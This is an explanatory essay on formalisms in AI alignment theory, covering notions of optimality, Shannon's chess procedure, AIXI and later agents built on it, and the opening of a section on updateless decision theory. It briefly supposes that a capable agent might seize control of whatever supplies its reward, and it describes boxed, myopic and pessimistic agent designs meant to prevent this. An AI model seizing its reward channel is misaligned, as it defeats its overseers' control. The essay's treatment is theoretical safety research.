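# Optimal in Principle or Useful to Build On: How Formal Proposals in AI Alignment Fare

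## What does it mean for a formalism to be optimal, and to be built on?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. Some of it is experimental, and the rest is theory that consists largely of formalisms, which are mathematical definitions of a problem, an agent or a procedure, precise enough to prove things about. Some formalisms come with a proof that nothing could do better. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI because its definition requires computations that no computer can finish. Other formalisms have no such proof. For example, the reward models used to train chatbots rest on a simple formula for how people choose between two answers. The formula is at best roughly true, but a great deal of later work uses these models.

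A formalism is "optimal in principle" if it is provably best by a stated criterion under stated assumptions, whether or not anyone can compute it. There are several criteria of "best", and they give conflicting answers even in very small problems. A formalism is "generative" if later work gets new theorems, algorithms, experiments or sharper problems from it (the word has nothing to do with generative AI models).

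### A small example

Suppose a robot loads parcels onto a conveyor belt for two hours. Each hour it can run slow and load 6 parcels, or run fast and load 10. After a fast hour the belt may jam, and clearing it takes the whole next hour. The chance of a jam is 10% on a smooth belt and 90% on a worn one. The robot does not know which belt it has.

Each belt is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task in which the next state (running or jammed) and the reward (parcels) depend only on the present state and action. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), attributes the popularity of MDPs to their being simple enough for existing algorithms yet general enough to cover many interesting problems. Most Atari games qualify as MDPs once a programmer combines the last four frames into one observation. However, the agent must be able to see everything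 relevant about its situation. In the most general setting it may not be able to, and what happens next may depend on the entire history.

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations. If the robot doesn't choose at random, it has four policies, because it picks one of two speeds for the first hour and one of two for the second in case the belt is still running. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, here the number of parcels loaded. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Running fast twice on the smooth belt has an expected utility of 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

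A single figure for a robot that doesn't know its belt also requires a prior, the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has observed anything. The last column below uses an even prior, with a probability of one half on each belt.

| First hour, then second | Smooth belt | Worn belt | Average under an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| slow, fast | 16 | 16 | 16 |
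| fast, slow | 15.4 | 10.6 | 13 |
| slow, slow | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Observations then change the probabilities by Bayes' law, which *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) introduces as the way to refine a belief when evidence arrives. The law multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the robot runs fast for an hour and the belt does not jam, the probability of a smooth belt goes from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

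Longer tasks require a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. The usual method is a discount, a sequence of weights γ₁, γ₂, … with a finite sum. The value of a policy is then E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …), where rₜ is the reward at step t and E denotes expectation. If the rewards are between 0 and 1, so is the value.

### Five senses of "optimal"

The most familiar criterion, Bayes optimality, is to do best on average under a prior. Under the even prior, the robot should go slow and then fast, for 16 parcels against 15. If the probability of a smooth belt is 0.8 instead, running fast twice is best, with 17.4 parcels; the best policy changes at 0.625. A Bayes-optimal policy is therefore optimal relative to a prior. This is harmless if the prior comes from a maintenance log, but much less so if somebody picked it for mathematical convenience.

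Pareto optimality needs no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Going slow twice fails because slow-then-fast beats it on both belts, and fast-then-slow fails because going fast twice beats it on both. The other two policies are Pareto optimal, so the criterion is a useful filter when there are two belts. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal for any class of environments.

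Pareto optimality is an empty guarantee for large classes of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, even one that always presses the same button. Suppose a second policy does better than the first in some environment. Then there must be a history after which the two act differently. We can construct a computable environment that produces exactly that history, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 forever to any other. The second policy does worse in this environment, so it does not dominate the first.

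Asymptotic optimality is the criterion for an agent with years ahead of it, which has time to learn. It requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero over time in every environment of the class. If the robot works indefinitely, running fast delivers about 9.1 parcels an hour on the smooth belt and 5.3 on the worn one, while running slow delivers 6 on either. The right policy is therefore to run fast on the smooth belt and slow on the worn one, but only running fast gives any evidence about which belt the robot has.

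A Bayes-optimal robot may never collect that evidence. If it discounts the future and starts nearly certain that the belt is worn, it expects to lose more from a test than it would gain, so it runs slow forever, even on a smooth belt. Laurent Orseau proved a general result of this kind for Bayesian agents over all computable environments, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* recounts. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) proves that the expected gap for such an agent goes to zero.

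Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on how well an agent performs over any finite period, so an agent can waste its first million hours and still qualify. The agent also has to keep exploring, including dangerous options, because any option might lead to something better. Catt, with Cohen and others, showed that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated. An agent in an inescapable trap still meets the definition, because all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal.

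Regret is closer to what an owner of the robot would care about. It is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy in a comparison class, and in the standard version that class contains every policy, including the one that would suit the true environment best. After m steps:

R(m) = (expected total reward of the best policy for this environment) − (expected total reward of the agent)

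For the two-hour robot, running fast twice has regret 0 on the smooth belt and 5 on the worn one, while running slow and then fast has regret 3 on the smooth belt and 0 on the worn one. Over long runs the usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that R(m)/m goes to zero. No agent can guarantee this in general environments. For example, one action might lead to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. Whichever it picks, there is an environment in which its regret is m. Leike proves sublinear regret for Thompson sampling by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

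A policy with low regret over a fixed period can also have a lower long-run average reward than a policy with much higher regret. In an example adapted from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses among 101 levers. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other hundred, each equally likely, gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over a hundred pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull lever 1 every time, for a total regret of 1. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1, and its regret is about 50. But only Thompson sampling ever finds that lever, so on an endless run it has the higher average reward.

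In the remaining sense, the optimal policy is the one with the best worst case, meaning the best result in its least favourable environment. Slow-then-fast is optimal in this sense too, with a guaranteed 16. This standard can be very cautious when the environment is not adversarial, but it makes more sense in a two-player game, where an opponent is trying to bring about the worst case.

Researchers disagree on which sense of optimality a general learning agent should satisfy. Catt describes some candidates as too strong to achieve and others, such as Pareto optimality, as too weak to be useful. Leike's thesis describes asymptotic optimality as the only criterion that is both non-trivial and independent of a prior, but leaves open what a good criterion would be.

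### Shannon's chess machine

Chess illustrates the difference between an optimal procedure and a usable one. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists every legal move from the present position, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine then labels each final position a win, a draw or a loss and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. The resulting policy has the best possible worst case. The procedure is an unbounded solution, meaning a full specification that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power.

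Shannon then estimated how much computation this would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries. Chess has no known shortcut like the one for Nim, a simpler game in which a player can work out whether a position is won with a short calculation on the binary digits of the piles. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

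So Shannon replaced the exact label with a guess. It adds 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and 200 for the king, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. It then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total. Shannon called the smaller coefficients "merely the writer's rough estimate". The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards as before, taking the minimum at the opponent's turns and the maximum at its own. If three candidate moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 after the opponent's best replies, it plays the first.

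Both procedures use the same backward reasoning, but the proof no longer applies when a machine searches only two moves deep with a rough score, so there is no guarantee about the result of the game.

In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match, defeating Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*. Even if it could have searched whole variations at that rate, it would have needed about 10¹⁰⁴ years to find Shannon's perfect first move. Programmers had by then added a good deal to Shannon's rough procedure, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. But chess programs still followed the approach he had laid out, according to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997).

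Catt credits the perfect procedure for chess with paving the way for practical chess programs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the same history to argue that alignment theory should look for unbounded solutions first. But Shannon took the theorem that every position is won, drawn or lost from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 work on games. His new contribution, and the part a computer could run, was a rough score combined with a limited search. Judging how much later programs built on each part requires a definition of "building on".

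### What counts as being built on

Later work builds on a formalism if it would fail, or lose its subject, without that formalism. This is a better test than citations, which are a poor measure because authors cite famous definitions out of courtesy. Five kinds of use pass this test, and a reader can check each against the later work.

- Later authors extend it with new theorems. The proof that Pareto optimality is trivial uses Hutter's definitions and would mean nothing without them, so it counts, although the result is unwelcome.
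- Someone approximates it with an algorithm. There should be a stated relation between the two, such as a limit in which they agree. Shannon's limited search qualifies, because with enough depth it reaches the end of every game.
- A later system contains it as a component. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, follows an exploring policy while there is enough left to learn and switches to the Bayes-optimal policy for the rest of the time.
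- Researchers use it as a foil, and its failure defines a problem. Once Orseau had shown that Bayesian agents can stop exploring too early, "add enough exploration" became a precise task with a criterion of success.
- People deploy it, in a product or service that others rely on.

These uses can overlap. BayesExp includes the Bayes-optimal policy as a component and is also designed to address that policy's failure. Deployment differs somewhat from the other four uses because a company can put a formula into a product used by millions without anyone learning anything new from the formula. Deployment also depends on money and timing, which have little to do with the mathematics.

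The formalisms in the table differ considerably in what their proofs cover. In the table, a base policy is a trusted or ordinary source of behaviour from which an optimiser should not stray far, and KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another.

| Formalism | Date | What it is optimal for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, an ideal learning agent | 2000 | Expected discounted reward, averaged over all computable environments | Unlimited computation; an agent separate from its environment; a universal prior |
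| Updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance | 2009 | Expected utility as judged by the prior, before any observation | The agent can work out what follows from its adopting each policy |
| Code-reading agents, which cooperate if they can prove that the other will | 2014 | No general optimum; provable cooperation with copies, and no exploitation, in a one-off prisoner's dilemma | Each agent can read the other's source code and search for proofs about it |
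| Reward models fitted to human comparisons | 2017 | Fit to the data only: the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable | The odds of preferring one option depend on the difference in reward, by a fixed formula |
| Quantilizers, which pick at random among the better actions of a base policy | 2016 | Expected utility, subject to a cap on how far any expected cost can exceed the base policy's | A base policy whose expected costs are acceptable |
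| KL penalty, a charge for departing from a base policy | 2019, for language models trained on human comparisons | Expected score minus a multiple of the KL divergence | A base policy whose probabilities a computer can evaluate |
| Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge | 2018 | With best play, correct answers to far harder questions than the judge could settle alone | Best play on both sides; a judge who can reliably check the final step |
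| Logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements | 2016 | No efficient betting strategy can win without limit against it at bounded risk | Very large but finite computing time; guarantees that hold in the long run |

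## What has later work taken from AIXI?

AIXI combines two older ideas, planning by expected utility and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting a sequence whose source is unknown. Hutter introduced the theory in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and described it as parameterless. It turned out to have a parameter, and a good deal of later work starts from that flaw or from others in the definition.

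### How AIXI chooses an action

Solomonoff's method uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose somebody feeds it coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1/1024, and a particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Sequences that a short program can produce are therefore much more probable. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x.

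The prior predicts very well. Let cₜ be the probability it gives to the symbol that actually comes at step t. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter shows that for any computable sequence

(1 − c₁)² + (1 − c₂)² + … ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(x)

If the shortest program has 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 35. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability below 1/2, the left-hand side grows by more than 0.25, so this can happen at most 138 times, however long the sequence is.

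An agent also influences what it sees, so each hypothesis in AIXI is a program q that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) writes the rule for the action at time t in one line. In the version below, the brackets after each operator show what it ranges over, and m is how many steps ahead the agent looks.

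aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards so far plus one imagined continuation. Programs that contradict the history drop out, which does the work of Bayes' law.
- [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] is the total reward in that continuation.
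- Each Σ(or) averages over what the environment might send back at that step.
- Each max picks the best action at that step, given what the agent would have seen by then.
- The argmax at the front returns the action to take now.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two programs still fit its history. Under the 10-bit program, button A gives a reward of 1 on every press from now on and button B gives nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program is four times as likely, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With three presses left, starting with A has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, because the agent would switch to B after one failure. Starting with B has an expected total of 2.2.

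AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can determine in general which of them will ever produce the required output. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) also defines a bounded version, which outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l. Its computation time is of the order t × 2^l, and the factor 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is 100 bits.

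### What Hutter proved, and what weakened it

In any computable environment μ, AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected squared errors add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the environment's complexity. This guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so AIXI may never learn what other actions would have led to.

Good actions are harder to guarantee than good predictions. Hutter acknowledged that no acting agent can have a bound like the one for prediction, and he labelled AIXI's "universal optimality" a claim that he expected to hold. He did show that AIXI gets the highest average reward under its own prior, which follows from the definition, and that it is Pareto optimal. He also proved that if some policy eventually reaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, then a Bayes-optimal agent for that class does so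 too. The class of all computable environments has no such policy, because some of those environments contain inescapable traps.

The Pareto result is empty because every policy is Pareto optimal in that class, and Leike and Hutter also undermined the guarantee about average reward. The hidden parameter here is the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for prediction, because translating programs between machines adds a fixed number of bits and therefore a bounded number of errors. But an agent that acts can keep a false belief forever if it never tests it, like the robot that never tests its belt.

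Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which keeps the agent on one fixed policy by making it expect a penalty for departing from it. The policy π can be any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Given an ordinary universal mixture ξ, an environment ν is constructed that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives weight ½ to ν and ε/2 to ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1+ε). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1+ε), so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If π is doing nothing and ε = 0.01, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward.

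As a result, AIXI can do worse than random guessing. If the policy π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, so does AIXI. Leike and Hutter also showed that, for a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on the Legg-Hutter measure, which defines intelligence as average reward under the universal prior. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some machine makes all policies exactly equal in value.

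It is hard to say what makes a machine reasonable, even if nobody would choose one like this. A natural requirement is that it can run the programs of some standard machine with few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine meets it, needing only 7 when ε = 0.01. Requiring a short translation in the other direction as well would exclude some complicated policies, but it leaves open which machine should be the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. AIXI may still behave well on every machine that anyone would actually pick, but the theory does not determine which one to pick.

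### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI by replacing both halves of its rule, planning and learning. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or thousand possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, instead of enumerating them all as the exact calculation would. For learning, they replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from recent bits of the history, at most 96 in these experiments, and smaller trees get more weight. Context tree weighting computes this mixture efficiently.

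The agent was tested on nine small problems. In one, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 each time it listens for the tiger, which reveals the correct position 85% of the time. It came close to optimal play on this problem after 25,000 steps of experience, with 25,000 simulated futures and about 11 seconds of search per decision. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, took 5 million steps of experience but only a tenth of a second per decision. The agent did at least as well as two competing general learners on every problem where they were compared. The largest problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and the best possible score is unknown.

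With enough samples, the planning half converges to AIXI's exact calculation for whatever model it has. The learning half keeps the form of AIXI's mixture and its bias towards simplicity but gives up its universality, so it cannot detect a regularity that depends on something 200 bits back. Rather than relying on Bayesian planning for exploration, as AIXI does, the agent took random actions during learning, at first 90% of the time or more and then gradually less often. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the approach by running the tree mixture on logical descriptions of the history, so that a designer can supply background knowledge.

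### An agent outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second AIXI or the machinery on which AIXI runs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating them. Events in the game cannot overwrite the player's policy, whereas a real AI system runs on a computer that somebody can unplug, damage or reprogram.

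Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made this contrast the basis of a research programme in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of that world or treat its own choice as an input from outside. It also has to trust successors that may be smarter than it is, and keep its own parts from working against each other. AIXI avoids all of these problems by assumption, which makes it useful for stating them.

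The obvious repair is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the entire history, actions included, as though a single program had produced all of it. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis, so they carried one out, calling the agent joint AIXI. They show that it can fail to learn even a simple rule. In an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, there is an infinite sequence of actions on which joint AIXI never settles on this rule. The Solomonoff prior "leaks" probability because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one solves the problem for deterministic environments, but the question is open for random ones. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, since an adversary chooses the actions in the proof and joint AIXI might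 never choose them itself.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, are a more thorough repair. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

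An agent with such an oracle can plan over all environments that use the same oracle, including those that contain the agent itself. This settled an old question in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players learn to predict one another if each player's prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The difficulty was to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They also proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. Bayes-optimal agents may fail to converge because they can stop exploring too early.

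Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can keep revising its guesses about the oracle's answers and each guess will eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. In this respect the repaired agent is closer to being computable than AIXI is known to be. But it still needs unlimited computation, so we can learn little from it about an agent that is smaller than its world.

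Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine reflective oracles with joint prediction. Their agent assigns probabilities to entire universes, each of which generates both what the agent sees and what it does. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings, and its own actions can be evidence about other agents. Such evidence is common because the simplicity prior favors shorter programs, and a program that describes one kind of agent and uses it twice is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. So the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it to some degree.

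This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability p expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score when p exceeds 5/7, and p is 1 for an exact copy. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's always defects.

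Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to count one's own choice as evidence in this way, and Meulemans and colleagues side with those who think it is. They prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it depends on each agent's own beliefs.

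### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI and its earlier relatives all predict the environment and then use those predictions to choose actions. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning that the system learns directly how much reward tends to follow an action, without predicting what it will observe. For years nobody could show that a model-free agent can be optimal in general environments, and several works on the theory list this as an open problem. Kim and Lee (2026) solved it in *A Model-Free Universal AI* with an agent called AIQI.

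AIQI keeps AIXI's idea of a mixture over a vast class of hypotheses, but each hypothesis predicts only the return, the discounted reward over the next H steps. The agent evaluates each available action under the mixture and takes the one with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ, it acts at random instead.

The agent learns an action's true return only H steps later, so its records always lack the most recent returns. Kim and Lee therefore write the return into the history only once every N steps, with N greater than H, and keep N such records with different starting points. One of them is always up to date when the agent needs a prediction.

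They then prove that, for any ε above zero, suitable settings make the agent's value eventually stay within ε of the best possible value in every environment of the class. For example, if ε is 0.1 and each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, their conditions hold when the agent acts at random once in a thousand steps, looks 66 steps ahead, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth and records a return every 104 steps. AIXI has no such guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that any agent that never randomises must fail this standard for every ε below one quarter.

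AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the returns it predicts depend on its own future behaviour. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to meet this condition. AIQI is also weaker than AIXI at learning from actions someone else chose. If another person controls the actions for a long time while AIQI only watches, it learns how good each action is when followed by that person's behaviour, which may mislead it once it takes over. AIXI can learn from such a record whenever any policy can.

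The proof also led to a result about Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues defined in 2023. This agent predicts its own future actions along with the environment and plans only one step ahead. The original argument for its optimality relied on an assumption that Kim and Lee regard as unjustified. They added a little random exploration to the agent and proved a slightly weaker result without the assumption.

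### Changing what the agent wants and risks

Taking a random action once in a thousand steps is acceptable in a game but could be dangerous in a chemical plant. Maximising reward is also a problem in itself, because a sufficiently capable agent might find that the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of whatever supplies it. Some later agents based on AIXI keep its way of learning but change its goal or how it handles risk.

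*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes a boxed, myopic agent. The agent sits in a sealed room with a human operator and works in episodes of fixed length. It maximises only the reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so it can't gain reward by affecting the outside world and has no reason to seek power there. But the agent could learn a false model, for example one in which its reward depends on what a computer outside the room records later. The prior counters this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory, on the assumption that simulating the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room. A human mentor does the exploring, less often as the agent learns. The paper proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It also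 proves that the agent eventually stops trying to influence the outside world, with probability arbitrarily close to one if the memory penalty is severe enough. The argument depends on the memory assumption and on the room actually being sealed.

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) lists its hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a threshold, then chooses the policy with the best worst case over that list. A parcel robot that is 90% sure its belt is smooth rather than worn can ignore the worn belt if the threshold is 85%, but has to allow for it if the threshold is 95%. This agent too can hand control to a mentor. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its requests for help die away. If the threshold is high enough, it is also unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has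 never happened before, provided the event is simple enough to describe. The designers don't need to list possible disasters in advance. Neither agent is practical to run, but both have safety theorems, which AIXI never had. Cohen and others have since used similar methods to study KL penalties.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories, so that a designer could in principle specify the agent's goal. Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 for never pressing it. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives more utility, so every policy can be improved on. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the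 distant future make little difference to utility.

Later work also had to decide how to treat the leaked probability. When the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to what comes next sum to less than 1, this is usually taken to mean that the agent may die. In one example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and pays 1 per step. Action 2 pays 2, but each time it is taken there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the payment. Rewards are weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on.

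- Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.
- Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If the leak means death, the safe action is better. But a hypothesis may also leak probability because it has stopped making predictions, in which case the agent doesn't know what follows. Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic agent that then assumes the worst continuation. If a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 and the values are the same as before. In the example, the lowest possible reward is 1. Filling in the missing steps with 1 raises the value of action 2, the risky action, from 2/3 to 4/3, which makes it the better choice. Whether an agent risks its existence can therefore depend on how its designer interprets the missing probability in the prior.

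The pessimistic reading has the mathematical advantage that an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and do not think this advantage settles the matter. They see no strong reason to think that leaked probability tracks the chance of death, but also no inherent reason for ignorance to make an agent pessimistic.

### Which kinds of use AIXI has had

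| Kind of use | Descendants | What they take from AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems | Leike and Hutter on priors; Wyeth and Hutter on utility functions | The definition itself, as the object of the proofs |
| Approximation | Hutter's time-bounded agent; Veness and colleagues, with the 2022 extension | Planning over a mixture that favours simple hypotheses |
| Component | Cohen's boxed and pessimistic agents; Self-AIXI; Meulemans and colleagues | Bayesian learning over a very large class, with a different rule for choosing actions or a wider class |
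| Foil | Embedded agency; reflective oracles; joint AIXI; BayesExp; AIQI | A precise failure to repair, or a standard to match by other means |
| Deployment | None known | |

By this count, AIXI has led to a good deal of later work, and the papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it still does. Most of these works are theoretical, though, and Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-authored more than half of those in the table. The later work also draws more on how AIXI learns than on how it plans. Self-AIXI reduces planning to a single step, and AIQI drops both planning and the model of the environment.

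People outside the field would notice the empty row. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) concedes that modern AI is arguably not mainly driven by this theory, and that deriving practical algorithms that scale from it "remains elusive". It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. The concession carries weight because Hutter, Laurent Orseau, Cole Wyeth and Shane Legg, who developed much of the theory, co-wrote the paper. Legg was Hutter's doctoral student and later co-founded DeepMind, so AIXI may have influenced the industry through people rather than algorithms.

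Genewein and colleagues also see a possible link to language models. Training a large model to predict text rewards it for compressing the text, and one can view this as a bounded approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. On that view, a system that adds search and planning to a strong predictor follows AIXI's recipe. This may help explain why such systems work, and it could one day guide their design. But engineers did not derive language models from AIXI, and the models do not depend on it to work. The thermodynamics comparison is also generous to AIXI, because engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate how far a particular engine falls short of the ideal, whereas nobody can compute AIXI's score on a task of realistic size.

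## What has been built on updateless decision theory and on simpler code-reading agents?

AIXI discards every hypothesis that contradicts its observations. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to choose as if it had not observed anything yet. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then follows that policy whatever it goes on to observe. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises

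Σ(w) P(w) × U(w, π)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of the outcome in w if the agent follows policy π. An ordinary Bayesian agent would replace P(w) with the probability of w given what it has seen. The LessWrong user AlephNeil treats this difference as the whole theory in the explainer *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*

The two procedures usually lead to the same actions. The parcel robot does the same thing whether it plans both hours in advance or reconsiders after the first. The procedures can lead to different actions if the agent forgets things, or if something in the world responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions.

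### The counterfactual mugging

In the counterfactual mugging, a perfectly reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and learns that the coin landed tails.

An agent that updates on the coin flip will refuse to pay, because it can no longer win the $10,000 and would only lose $100. But under the prior, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the UDT agent pays. Before the flip, the updating agent would also have preferred the policy of paying, and would have committed to it if it could.

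Parfit's hitchhiker is a less exotic case. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. If the rescue is worth 10 and the payment costs 1, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Once in town, though, the traveller gains nothing by paying.

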